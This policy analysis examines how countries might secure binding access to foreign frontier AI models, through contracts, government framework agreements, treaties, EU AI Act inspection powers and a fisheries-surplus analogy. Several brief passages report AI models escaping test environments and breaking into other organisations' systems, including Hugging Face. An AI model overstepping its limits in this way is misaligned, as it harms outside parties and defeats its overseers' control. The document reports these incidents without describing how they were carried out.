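Stauffacher, who writes for the Geneva foundation ICT4Peace, would ask for less. His binding rules would cover only loss of control over AI and its misuse for biological, cyber or military harm, and only models trained with at least 10^26 to 10^27 operations. Nearly every country could sign without giving up anything it does now. He still thinks most would refuse unless the agreement included access, because it would otherwise look as though the countries with the technology were trying to stop others from catching up. He warns that much of the Global South believes the nuclear powers never properly delivered the help promised in Article IV of the NPT, so access to AI would have to be "real, funded, and early".

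A sceptic can object that sharing powerful models to reduce danger will spread it instead. Hosted access partly answers this objection, to the extent that the provider's safeguards hold. A more basic difficulty is that no state appears to have limited its own AI development in return for the use of another's models. A drafter would learn more from one such trade, even a modest one between allies, than from the nuclear analogy.

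### Owing access as a matter of fairness

Some supporters of sharing expect nothing in return. Dennis and colleagues identify two motives for such sharing, which are to spread economic growth and to let poorer countries shape a technology they will depend on. The UN's AI Advisory Body has appealed to both. Nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty, and only 17% of the targets behind the UN's development goals are on course for 2030. AI could help meet some of these targets, but several economic analyses expect richer countries to benefit sooner or more.

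Stauffacher also argues that AI can harm countries even if they don't use it. Countries that sell call-centre work, transcription and junior programming to foreign clients do many of the tasks that AI automates first, so they can lose that income to models built elsewhere. He quotes the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, who told the Security Council in December 2024 that a world of AI haves and have-nots "would be a world of perpetual instability".

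Companies already sell the main chatbots in most countries, and software is easier to export than machinery, so one could argue that an obligation is unnecessary. But subscriptions can be unaffordable in low-income countries, as the earlier figures showed, and a company can stop selling in a country.

A stronger reply is that frontier access is the wrong remedy for most of the unfairness. Stauffacher himself says that adapting open models to local languages, law, farming and health care delivers most of the benefit to development at a fraction of the cost of training new models. He also describes shortages of electricity and skills, so his evidence supports a duty to pay for electricity, data and skills training more clearly than it supports a right to the newest model. That would change if a trial showed that clinics or farm advisers did much better with a frontier model than with an adapted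 open one.

Cyber defence may already be an exception. Attackers do not use weaker tools against poorer countries, so a bank in a low-income country needs a strong defensive model about as much as a bank in Frankfurt does.

A powerful state could also use access to coerce recipients, by making it depend on votes or policies that have nothing to do with AI. Dennis and colleagues observe that people who want sharing to increase self-determination would see this as a flaw, while some who want it to serve foreign policy would see it as an advantage. The two groups can support the same programme but disagree about whether a recipient may ever rely on it. A donor can stop aid whenever the recipient displeases it, which is perhaps the best reason for those who argue from fairness to want an obligation and to be wary of aid.

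### What a promise is worth to the recipient

A country that expects to buy its frontier AI abroad must first decide whether it needs the best models. Leicht gives three reasons why it might. Its companies will compete with foreign rivals that have stronger models. Its officials will face growing volumes of AI-written filings, lawsuits and messages. Its defenders will face attackers who have stolen a leading model or use one nearly as good. He admits that some of this may not happen, but thinks the odds are high enough that a responsible government should not go without the best models.

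He then separates the dangers of importing, because they call for different precautions:

- **Price rises and worse service.** The country needs to be able to switch suppliers, so it should avoid building its systems around one.
- **Shortage.** A provider may divert scarce chips to its own training or to customers at home and blame circumstances. Nobody can stockpile AI use the way countries stockpile oil, so the country should buy from providers in several places.
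- **A complete cut-off.** Secure domestic computing for the most sensitive work helps, as does an allied developer to fall back on, such as France's Mistral, even if its models are weaker.

In his view, ordinary accounts protect against none of this because young companies keep changing their prices and products. He recommends framework agreements between governments and developers that set the terms for every company in the country. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that middle powers, countries with some international influence but no frontier developer, can lead in using such imported AI.

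*Import Imperatives*, which Leicht wrote soon after the February paper, described a cut-off as a "nuclear option" that would ruin the exporter's credibility for a long time. In June Washington cut off access for 19 days. In an interview with Reed (2026), recorded on 19 June while Fable 5 was still off, Leicht said that every strategy short of building a frontier model was a bet, for instance that the Americans would relent or that followers would keep up. He still preferred deals with the United States as a first step. The best evidence for his preference would be a framework agreement that kept the service running during a dispute, but there is no such case yet.

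### Building a model together

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) argues that countries importing AI are choosing between "dependency" and "weakness". If they adopt American or Chinese systems, the supplier can copy their data, withhold its best models or cut off the service. If they don't, their economies and armed forces fall behind. The November 2025 memo, co-written by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, proposes that middle powers build frontier models jointly. It estimates that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the EU 5%. The middle powers have a larger share of the talent, as 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

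Pooling makes economic sense because training costs the same however many countries use the model, while the cost of running it grows with use. Estimates of how much money the partners would need vary widely.

| What the figure covers | Amount | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| Leading training run in 2028 | $6.6 billion | Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025 |
| Hardware for the leading computing cluster in 2028 | $20.6 billion | Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025 |
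| Four-year project to compete at the frontier | About $500 billion, rising by about $100 billion for every six months' delay | Leicht, interviewed by Reed, June 2026 |
| Joint effort limited to industrial and physical AI | Several hundred billion dollars over several years | Brookings, September 2026 |
| EU tender for up to seven large AI data centres | Up to €10 billion of public money, meant to attract at least €20 billion more | Brookings, on the tender of July 2026 |
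| Capital spending of five US technology companies in 2026 | Over $700 billion | Brookings, September 2026 |

Leicht's estimate is about 24 times the cost of the blueprint's 2028 cluster, largely because the blueprint's figure covers one leading cluster, while Leicht's covers staying competitive for four years with roughly three million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips. By comparison, the blueprint counted computing power equivalent to 79,000 of the older H100 chips in the G7 countries other than the United States in October 2025. That count probably misses many chips, but no plausible correction would close the gap. The blueprint suggests that more efficient methods could make up for some of the shortfall, as DeepSeek and Mistral got fairly close to the frontier with less money, but it acknowledges that keeping up would take much more investment than the partners have planned. Hatz and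 Andersson Lipcsey, who worked on the blueprint, expect Europe to remain well behind the United States in computing power through 2030.

Even $500 billion comes to $125 billion a year, less than a fifth of what the five American companies expect to spend in 2026, though their spending also serves cloud customers. The G7 countries without the United States, joined by South Korea, Australia and the rest of Europe, could afford it. But Leicht told Reed that no treasury would currently pay its share of a speculative project with no clear customers. The partners would also need American chips and, at the start, American coding agents. Washington could withhold both or retaliate over trade and intelligence. Leicht concluded that the project probably wouldn't happen.

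Leicht, in *The Moonshot*, calls any lesser attempt at full independence "sovereignty theatre". A blogger writing as guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, praised the essay's honesty but warned that it could become a case for doing nothing. That seems a fair worry, since a government put off by the price of full independence could give up on cheaper precautions too. Brookings recommends some of these precautions: shared chip reserves, software that can move between suppliers, and public procurement that gives local developers reliable customers. A signed commitment from several finance ministries would strengthen the case for the blueprint more than another feasibility study would, while Leicht's view would gain support if the EU's data-centre tender went unfilled.

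One argument in the Uppsala paper for building models would hold even if access were perfectly reliable. A customer does not decide how a model is trained, what behaviour its training rewards or how fast its developer moves. In July OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked into another company, Hugging Face, and Britain's AI Security Institute reported alarming behaviour by Mythos 5 in cyber tests. A recipient with guaranteed access to a badly controlled model would still bear the risk of using it.

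The obvious objection is that a new developer could make the race worse. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey concede that a partnership would not favour safety by default, and claim only that it could choose a strategy outside the competition. A recipient might get some of that influence more cheaply by asking for testing rights and a say in safety decisions along with access.

A partnership would not remove the need for access obligations either. The blueprint guarantees members access to the models they build, but the data centres would be in particular countries, and a host government that fell out with its partners could order the operator to stop serving them. The members would need to write the same obligation into their own agreement, though it would bind a friendlier group.

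### Relying on open-weight models

The case for relying on open-weight models depends largely on how far they lag behind closed models, and published estimates vary. In November 2025 Abecassis and colleagues put the lag at more than six months, but wrote that some open models were only three months behind in certain capabilities. Leicht wrote in early 2026 that they were "usually a generation behind". *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian foreign-policy institute oiip, describes a "rubber-band dynamic" in which open models keep closing the gap within months, and concludes that second-tier states can get sufficient AI without training frontier models. In September 2026 Brookings called the Chinese models near-frontier and thought they weakened the commercial case for building another general-purpose model.

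Some of these figures are nearly a year old, and all of them are in effect averages across different tasks. Anthropic itself found in June that a Chinese model had identified the same software flaws as Fable 5, which suggests no gap on that task. But governments on both sides of the Atlantic have sought access to Mythos 5, which suggests a large gap in the hardest cyber work.

The harm from a given lag also depends on how the model is used. Leicht told Reed that learning of a new material a few months late hardly matters to a manufacturer if any factory would need 24 months to start making it. The delay matters a great deal if the leader can patent each discovery first, or if each improvement speeds up the next. It matters immediately to someone defending a network against a stronger attacker.

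Abecassis and colleagues expect the gap to widen because, once open models become dangerous enough, security agencies in the countries that produce them will press for their release to stop. Licences can also forbid important uses, as Meta's Llama licence does for most military ones. Commercial pressure also discourages open release. In the 80,000 Hours transcript, Leicht doubts that Americans would welcome a foreign project that gave away models four months behind the frontier, because American companies would have only those four months to sell each new model.

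Supporters of open models can answer that the same warnings have not stopped the releases so far. A comparison of open and frontier models on the tasks a country cares about, repeated every few months, would be more useful to it than a single figure for the lag. If the gap stayed small in health care and tax administration, the country could use open models there and save its bargaining power for an obligation to share access for cyber defence and research.

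### When the bargain works

A trade of access for safety commitments must pass two tests, which are clearer in algebra. Let *V* be the yearly value of the promised model to the recipient, and *A* the yearly value of the best alternative it could use without an agreement, such as an open-weight model. Let *C* be the yearly cost to the recipient of what it gives up, and *p* the probability that a recipient that keeps its commitments gets the service. If the service fails, the recipient uses the alternative.

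The recipient gains by joining only if

*p* × (*V* − *A*) > *C*.

Suppose, for illustration, that the frontier model is worth 100 to a country, the open one is worth 80, and the country loses 15 by making the commitments. With a 90% chance of delivery, the expected gain from access is 18 (90% of the 20-point difference), so the country should join. At 70% the gain is 14, and the country should stay out. It should also stay out if the chance of delivery remains at 90% but the open model improves to 85, because the gain is then only 13.5. Since the country compares the frontier model with the open one, every good open release makes access a weaker incentive. An American government that promotes open-weight exports, as CNAS recommends, reduces what it can later ask for in a safety agreement.

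Joining is not the same as complying. Let *r* be the chance that a recipient that cheats gets the service anyway, and *G* what it gains by cheating. It will comply only if

(*p* − *r*) × (*V* − *A*) > *G*.

Assume the original values and the 90% chance of delivery still hold, but a party that cheats has a 20% chance of keeping the service, perhaps because nobody notices. It then expects to lose 14 by cheating. If cheating spares it the full 15 it would lose by keeping its commitments, it will sign the agreement and break it.

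The threat of withdrawal deters cheating only to the extent that honest recipients are safe from it. When a provider cuts off compliant customers because of a trade dispute, a chip shortage or a quarrel with its own government, *p* falls towards *r* and the deterrent weakens. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use access both as general diplomatic leverage and as an incentive for safety, because each unrelated use of the threat makes it less effective against a breach. A drafter who wants the safety bargain therefore has to tie withdrawal fairly closely to breach. The June cut-off is a poor precedent because it hit every foreign user regardless of conduct.

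Timing further weakens the recipient's position, because the provider can cut off access in minutes, while a country that has given up its own frontier project cannot restart where it left off. Leicht estimates that a two-year delay would add about $400 billion to the cost. A cautious recipient should offer commitments that it can suspend as quickly as the provider can cut off access, such as inspections or limits on exporting chips, and keep its engineers and data centres working in the meantime.

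Recipients also differ on these tests. A country with no developers gives up little by promising not to train dangerous models, so modest access may be enough to persuade it to join, but its promise adds little to anyone's safety. South Korea or France would give up much more, and each already has domestic models to fall back on. Such countries will probably want a vote on how the shared models are trained and used, as well as the right to use them.

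## Choosing who is bound and by what instrument

The chance that a recipient gets the service it was promised (*p* in the algebra above) depends largely on who made the promise. The home state can forbid a developer from supplying a model but does not run the model itself, so a recipient needs promises from both the state and the developer.

A foreign recipient can seek promises of access through four instruments. The recipient can sign a contract with a developer. Its government can negotiate a framework agreement with the developer on behalf of the whole country. Its government can also make an agreement with another government. Finally, its legislature can impose a duty on every developer that wants to sell in the country's market.

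### Contracts with a developer

Under a contract, the developer owes a named customer a service and the customer owes payment. Either can bring a claim against the other in the court or arbitration the contract names. Outsiders normally can't, so a hospital that uses the model through another company's software has a claim only against that company.

Standard terms give a customer few grounds to sue. Leicht objects that the conditions of access are usually unenforceable, that customers have little room to negotiate how the developer treats sensitive data, and that they have no guarantee that they can move their work to another developer. A large customer can bargain for more, such as a monthly volume, notice before the developer retires a model, and a right to use its successor.

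A developer's home government can override even a well-negotiated contract. American courts generally excuse a party when a government order makes performance impracticable, unless the contract assigned that risk to that party. English courts take a similar view when performance would be illegal in the place where it has to happen. A foreign bank that lost Fable 5 in June would therefore probably have had no claim to damages. It could, however, have negotiated beforehand for a refund, cheap use of an older model and the right to leave without penalty. A developer can agree to these terms fairly easily because it can keep them whatever its government does.

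Buying the model through a cloud company does not avoid the problem, because the intermediary must also obey the order and the customer has no contract with the developer. In June, Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check whether any provider was still sending their requests to the suspended models through a managed service or secondary platform.

### Framework agreements between a government and a developer

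Leicht prefers a framework agreement with two layers. In the first, the developer supplies the government directly with capabilities the two have negotiated. In the second, the developer accepts guarantees and conditions for its later contracts with the country's companies. A small manufacturer would then get terms it could not have obtained alone.

The government can sue if the developer breaches the first layer. The manufacturer can rely on the second layer only if its own contract repeats the terms or the framework gives it a right to enforce them. English law allows a contract to give outsiders such a right, but the drafter should state the right expressly and identify who holds it.

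A government's signature does not make a document binding. The memoranda that Britain signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 state that they have no legal force. By contrast, the "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement" between Microsoft and G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates, binds its parties. Despite the title, CSET describes it as a company-to-company agreement, which the two companies negotiated with input from the US and Emirati governments. It accompanied Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42 in 2024.

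Microsoft and G42 have not published their agreement. Under the reported terms, G42 must comply with US export law, raise its security standards and screen customers to exclude Chinese entities. A joint committee is supposed to review compliance every quarter. Microsoft can seek financial penalties and can go to arbitration in London instead of the Emirati courts.

Nearly all of these duties protect the provider. A drafter could use the same structure to bind the provider instead, with a supply commitment and a committee that reviews whether the provider has met it. The provider's home state would still have to consent. Even with the agreement in place, Microsoft needed separate US approval in September 2024 to export advanced chips to the facility it runs in the Emirates.

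A framework agreement offers no more legal protection from the home state than an ordinary contract does. It may offer more political protection, because an order to stop supply would break a deal with an allied government as well as with its companies. How much this would deter the US government is unknown.

### Agreements between governments

In an agreement between governments, one state owes a duty to another, and usually only those states can invoke it. An Indian bank that lost access under an agreement between India and the United States would have to persuade the Indian government to complain.

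If the agreement is a treaty, the home state cannot excuse a breach by pointing to its own domestic law. But governments often prefer a memorandum of understanding, which normally creates no legal duty. The drafter should choose between the two early, because a memorandum can make the same promises as a treaty in much the same words and still leave the recipient with nothing to enforce.

A treaty can require the home state to let a developer supply access, or to make the developer supply it. The first requirement is much easier to obtain and would have been enough in June, when Anthropic was willing to continue. The second matters when the developer wants to stop, perhaps because it needs the chips for training or can charge someone else more.

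### How a state's duty reaches a developer

A treaty between the United States and Japan does not by itself oblige OpenAI to do anything. The United States, as the home state, has to pass the duty on to the company, and it can do so in several ways.

Legislation is the firmest instrument. In Britain a treaty has no effect in domestic law until Parliament legislates. Some treaties take effect directly in the United States, but in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Supreme Court refused to enforce an international obligation that no statute had implemented, and held that a presidential memorandum could not take the place of a statute. An American access statute would probably need two provisions. One would bar the Commerce Department from requiring a licence to supply models to named countries, except on stated grounds. The other would require developers above a certain size to offer their models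 there. Congress does not appear to have enacted either.

A standing export licence or licence exception takes less effort. An exception lets companies supply controlled goods without applying each time, provided they meet its conditions. US regulations have one, Strategic Trade Authorization, for many sensitive goods going to a few dozen friendly countries. CSET describes a voluntary programme that approves data-centre operators in advance to receive advanced chips. A government could combine the two by authorising developers to serve vetted users in named countries.

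An authorisation of this kind removes an obstacle but does not compel anyone to supply access. It is also easy to withdraw. US regulations allow the Commerce Department to revise, suspend or revoke any licence exception without notice, and its June letter to Anthropic required a licence for every destination. An agreement would be worth little unless it required the department to give notice before revoking the authorisation and limited its use of letters to individual companies. Without that limit, the department could leave the exception in place and impose a licence requirement on the developer by letter.

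Procurement and priority orders can compel supply, at least in principle. A government that buys a lot of AI can require in its contracts that the developer also serve allies. This works only on developers that want the government's business, and Anthropic's dispute with the US military earlier in 2026 showed that a developer may refuse some of that business on the terms offered.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require American companies to accept certain orders and fill them before others, and its definition of national defence includes helping foreign nations with their military or critical infrastructure. The president could arguably use it to have an allied power grid's request for a defensive cyber model filled first. The Pentagon already has non-binding arrangements with more than a dozen allies to help each other obtain priority deliveries of defence goods.

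The president can also use the Defense Production Act to put foreign buyers behind domestic ones. In April 2020, the day after the White House invoked the act against the mask manufacturer 3M, the company disclosed that the administration had asked it to stop exporting respirators to Canada and Latin America. Congress has to renew the act's main powers periodically, and the act allows but does not require the president to help an ally. A treaty that relies on the act should therefore commit the president to use it in defined circumstances.

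### Why the executive's word is not enough

An American president can make an international commitment without a vote in Congress, and a successor can usually end it the same way. Barack Obama joined the Iran nuclear deal in 2015 on his own authority, and Donald Trump left it in 2018. Regulations are only slightly more durable. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, would have let companies in 18 allied countries obtain advanced chips with few restrictions. The Trump administration rescinded it that May.

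Foreign access can be disrupted even without a change of president. The White House interfered with the access of Britain's AI Security Institute in September 2026 and relented in October. The reversal, as described in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026), permits developers to share models with the institute but does not guarantee that they will. In a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was asked how durable the arrangement was. He replied that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

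Congress can undo promises too. It can pass a statute that overrides an earlier treaty in American courts, even though the United States would then be in breach of international law, and it can refuse to fund whatever the president has promised. Legislative approval therefore doesn't make a promise permanent, but anyone who wants to end it has to win a vote, which takes longer than withdrawing by letter and gives the recipient time to prepare.

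China's leaders need less consent at home, which makes it easier for them both to keep a promise of access and to drop it. A foreign recipient would have little reason to expect a Chinese court to hold the government to the promise.

### What the existing deals promise

Governments and companies have announced many international AI deals since 2024, and most are much more precise about chips and buildings than about the use of models.

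The **US–UAE partnership**, for example, includes figures for chips, land and power but does not reserve any volume of model use for Emirati users. CSET reported in October 2025 that a preliminary agreement might allow the export of up to 500,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips a year to the Emirates. American companies would operate about 400,000 of these there, and 100,000 would go to G42. G42 would fund and build the Stargate UAE data centre in Abu Dhabi, while OpenAI and other American companies would supply and run the models. OpenAI did announce that ChatGPT would be available across the country, but that is much less than a duty to provide its best model.

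The two governments have continued to work on the partnership. The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) reports that their joint AI working group first met in April 2026. In November the UAE, Britain, Japan and other members of Pax Silica signed the San Francisco Declaration. According to the State Department, it sets out which technologies and infrastructure matter to AI supply chains and "declares that safeguarding them is a shared endeavour". The department's verbs, such as "affirms" and "declares", commit the signatories to very little, and only to protecting technology.

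Saudi Arabia's deals differ in who controls the equipment. Amazon would run the cloud service in a $5 billion project with Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, while Humain would run its own data centres with an initial 18,000 Nvidia chips. Humain would have more control in its own data centres, but no frontier model to run there unless a developer supplied one. In November 2025 the White House said a new memorandum would give the kingdom access to leading American AI systems. This may be the closest any of these governments has come to promising access to models, but "systems" could also mean chips or cloud services, and a supplier would choose the interpretation that suited it.

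**OpenAI's country partnerships** offer governments help with data centres and versions of ChatGPT adapted to their citizens. Leicht considers these deals a start but says most are limited in scope and not designed to supply a whole economy. Writing in early 2026, he thought the **US–UK Tech Prosperity Deal** came closest to what he wants, although it had stalled by then. The deal is a memorandum signed in September 2025, whose AI provisions cover joint research and cooperation between the two countries' testing bodies. Whatever its status a year later, it did not stop the White House from asking developers to bypass the British body.

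Through the **American AI Exports Program**, created by executive order in July 2025, the US government invites groups of American companies to offer foreign buyers AI models together with chips, data systems and applications. Like most such orders, this one states that it creates no right enforceable against the US government, so a buyer would have to get its guarantee of continued access from the companies.

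NATO has no common rule either. Stanciuc reported that the dispute over who could use the most cyber-capable models came up only in informal conversations at the alliance's Ankara summit in July.

### The recipient's own law

The European Union has created a binding duty without asking developers or their home states to agree. A developer that sells a general-purpose model in the EU must give the European Commission information about the model and, on request, access to it. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026.

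Article 91 of the AI Act lets the European Commission request a developer's technical documentation and "any additional information that is necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance". If that is not enough, Article 92 in the Commission's consolidated text lets its AI Office evaluate the model. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate risks on a European scale, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission may then request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and must state its reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusal.

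The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (20 July 2026) specifies what that access may include. The Commission can ask for the weights, the machines that host the model, and "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". It can also set minimum speeds and volumes, and make the developer switch off logging so that it cannot watch the tests. These terms are more exact than any in the published supply deals, and someone drafting a right to use a model could copy the provisions on speed, volume and deadlines almost unchanged.

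Under Article 101, as published by the European Commission, a developer that intentionally or negligently withholds access faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The European Commission's AI Office sent its first requests for information under the EU AI Act in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mätzler, who represents developers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for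 information* that each letter was titled "Simple request for information", but found the requests less simple than the title suggests.

The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions in early November, after their models had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press.

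Formal proceedings could begin in December or January, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far sent OpenAI and Anthropic only requests for information. Its power to demand access to a model therefore appears untried, at least against them. The Commission also needs somewhere to examine models, and is still building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

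It is not entirely clear which models the Act covers. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains that the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so experts doubt it applies to the summer's incidents. A Commission official argued that it can apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The same doubt could limit access to gated models, because a developer that keeps its strongest model from European customers may be able to argue that the Commission has no right to inspect it.

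The EU did gain access to one such model in September, when its cybersecurity agency began testing Mythos 5. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) says that Brussels had been negotiating with Anthropic for access. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) puts the delay at three months. The prospect of a formal demand may have helped the negotiators, but the EU, like Britain's institute, got access with the developer's agreement.

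Access under Article 92 is for evaluation only, so it gives European hospitals and utilities no right to use the model. The outside experts the Commission appoints must keep what they learn confidential, and access is justified only while the evaluation lasts.

The Act's sanctions can also reduce Europeans' access. In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the market before finishing its investigation. That makes sense for a safety law, but banning the supplier does not help a recipient that wants continued supply.

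Businesses that build a model into their own products have a right to complain to the AI Office, for example if the developer has not supplied the required technical documentation. This is the closest the Act comes to giving users a claim, but it does not let a business complain merely because the developer has stopped selling to it.

A country could instead pass a law requiring any developer that sells a model there to also offer its newest model, on the same terms it gives customers at home. The developer would owe this duty to the country or its customers, and a regulator or court could enforce it. But the developer could leave, so the law would work only in a market too valuable to give up. The EU might be large enough, but most countries are not unless several pass the same law together.

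The developer's home state can also order it to disobey a foreign law requiring access. In June the Commerce Department threatened Anthropic with criminal penalties, and a company facing prosecution at home will probably accept a fine abroad. European companies faced a similar choice in 2018, when the EU forbade them to comply with revived American sanctions on Iran, and many large companies left Iran anyway. A foreign access law is therefore useful mainly against a developer that wants to cut off foreigners for its own reasons.

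### Signing with companies or with Washington

In June, Leicht advised countries to make deals with AI companies and avoid technology treaties with Washington, which an unrelated quarrel could easily derail. Leicht suggested offering the companies data-centre capacity in return for the same access as American customers. If Washington later tried to cut these countries off, companies with large investments there would lobby for exemptions.

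The June directive is an awkward test for this advice because it stopped a company that wanted to keep serving foreign customers. Even after the controls ended, Anthropic withheld Mythos 5 from its foreign partners while it consulted the government. The company's interests matched those of its foreign customers much more closely on the model it sold to the public than on the model the government cared about most.

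In Leicht's defence, no foreign government is known to have had the kind of deal he recommends with Anthropic in June. A company with billions of dollars invested in Norwegian or Japanese data centres might have lobbied harder for those countries and obtained an exemption sooner. The alternative, a deal with Washington, has no better record, since Britain's stalled. Leicht's argument would be stronger if a developer with large foreign investments won an exemption for the host country during a future cut-off.

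His advice seems right about the terms of supply but wrong about permission to supply. A company controls price, volume, notice, parity and a fallback model, so a government should get those commitments from the company in a binding framework agreement. Only the home state can promise not to forbid supply, so the recipient still has to ask it for that promise. It can limit the request to an advance authorisation for vetted users that the home state can withdraw only after notice. Washington would give up less by granting this than by granting a general right to American models, and a trade dispute could disrupt fewer parts of the arrangement. If the recipient has the bargaining power, it should ask for the promise in a statute. Otherwise, it should assume the promise may last only as long as the administration that made it.

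The four instruments compare as follows.

| Instrument | Who owes what to whom | Who can sue | What the home state can override | Closest existing example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract between a recipient and a developer | The developer owes a named customer a service; the customer owes payment | Either party | All supply, by order; the developer is usually excused, but refunds and exit rights can survive | Commercial accounts for Fable 5 |
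| Framework agreement between a government and a developer | The developer owes the government a service, and owes local companies agreed terms | The government; local companies only if the text or their own contracts say so | The same as for a contract, at a higher diplomatic cost | OpenAI's country partnerships, though most are narrower |
| Agreement between governments | The home state owes the recipient state a duty not to forbid supply, or to make developers supply | Usually only the two states, and only if the agreement is binding | Everything in practice, if only the executive has promised; a statute makes this slower | US–UK Tech Prosperity Deal, a memorandum with no supply duty |
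| The recipient's own law | Every developer in the market owes whatever the law requires | The regulator, and users if the law lets them | It cannot repeal the law, but can forbid the developer to comply | EU AI Act, for inspection only |

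## Working out how much access there is to share, and who decides

A provider that promises only its spare capacity, and alone decides how much is spare, can deliver nothing without breaking a binding promise of access. Most AI deals reserve no volume of model use, so their drafters have not had to face this problem. Negotiators faced it when dividing up fish, vaccines and oil, and they chose very different rules.

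### Spare capacity and releasable models

The surplus is the access left to share after the provider's own uses and its home market's prior claims. It includes both quantity, meaning the inference capacity that nobody with a better claim is using, and capability, meaning which models the provider and its home state consider safe to release abroad, and how long after release at home. A recipient needs both. In June 2026 the US directive removed the capability but left the quantity unchanged, since Anthropic's data centres kept running.

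The amount of access available to share in a given month depends partly on how the provider chooses to divide its chips between its own work and its customers. Leaving capacity unused is expensive. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), uses a financial model of AI data centres to estimate that a 100-megawatt site filled with Nvidia's Blackwell chips earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. At that rate, keeping 5% of one site idle in case a foreign recipient needs it would cost about $10 million a month.

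The same paper calculates that a company should be willing to pay at least double the American price of electricity to open a data centre one year sooner, which suggests that capacity is scarce. Building a data centre takes about 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States and two to three years in most of the other countries the paper covers. A provider that runs short in spring therefore cannot build more capacity by autumn, so the agreement has to divide what exists.

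Even when chips are plentiful, foreign customers may have less capable models than domestic customers because they get each new model later. Suppose, for illustration, that a provider releases a new model at home every four months and releases each one abroad six months after its home release. Foreign customers would then always be one or two models behind.

Some models stay inside the company for a long time. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, and said it did not plan to release anything that strong at mathematics for several months. An agreement limited to "generally available" models would not have covered that model, or Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic shared with a few outside partners but kept off general sale. Apart from safety, providers have a commercial reason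 to wait. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that stronger models give a developer better internal tools for making the next generation, so a model can be worth more in the provider's own research than on sale.

### Why the recipient cannot see either

The provider's own records show how many chips it has, what each is being used for, which unreleased models exist and how they did in safety tests, while the recipient sees slow replies, usage limits and launch announcements. Slow replies could equally mean that there is a genuine shortage, that the provider has started a large training run or that it has found a customer who pays more. Leicht adds that AI exporters might hold back supply to keep prices up, as the oil cartel OPEC does.

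The home state usually knows more than the recipient but less than the provider. The US government learns a good deal about what new models can do by previewing them, but it has less reason to know how many of a company's chips are in use for research at any given time.

The unit of measurement also favours whoever has the records. If the agreement promises a number of tokens, the provider must supply more computation when a new model needs more for each token, and may respond by steering the recipient to a smaller model. If it promises hours of chip time, the recipient gets fewer answers from the better model. An agreement could promise both chip time and a minimum number of tokens from a named class of model. It should also specify the time of day when access is provided, because a provider could otherwise meet its quota while the recipient's offices are closed.

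### Sharing what is left over

The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) contains the best-known duty to share a surplus. It gives a coastal state control over fishing in its exclusive economic zone, which can extend 200 nautical miles from shore. The state determines the allowable catch, meaning the total that all boats may take (Article 61), and how much of that total its own fleet is able to catch (Article 62). If the fleet cannot take all of it, the state must give other states access to the rest, on conditions it sets.

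If a state allows a catch of 100,000 tonnes and its fleet can take 70,000, it owes foreigners access to the other 30,000. It can reduce that to nothing by lowering the allowable catch to 70,000 tonnes for conservation, or by reporting that its fleet has grown enough to take the full 100,000. FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, says each such decision can be regarded as a condition of foreign access.

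The convention limits the state's choice by requiring it to take account of the best scientific evidence it has, aim for the best use of the stock, and exchange catch statistics with the other states concerned. But Article 297(3) lets the state refuse binding settlement of any dispute about its fishing rights in the zone, expressly including disputes about the allowable catch, its harvesting capacity and the allocation of the surplus.

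A state that objects to a coastal state's decision can insist only on conciliation, and only for certain complaints. The two that concern access are that the coastal state has arbitrarily refused to determine its catch and capacity, and that it has arbitrarily refused to allocate a surplus "it has declared to exist". A coastal state that declares a surplus of zero has refused neither. The conciliators may not substitute their judgement for the coastal state's, and neither side has to accept their report.

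The fisheries scheme fits AI closely. The home state's judgement about which models are safe to export corresponds to the allowable catch, and the provider's own use corresponds to the fleet's capacity. Safety, like conservation, is a real concern, but it can also serve as a respectable reason to declare less available to share. A provider or home state will probably offer this residual rule first, because it requires them to give up the least. It may also be the only rule a government can sign without having to explain to its own companies why foreigners were given priority over them.

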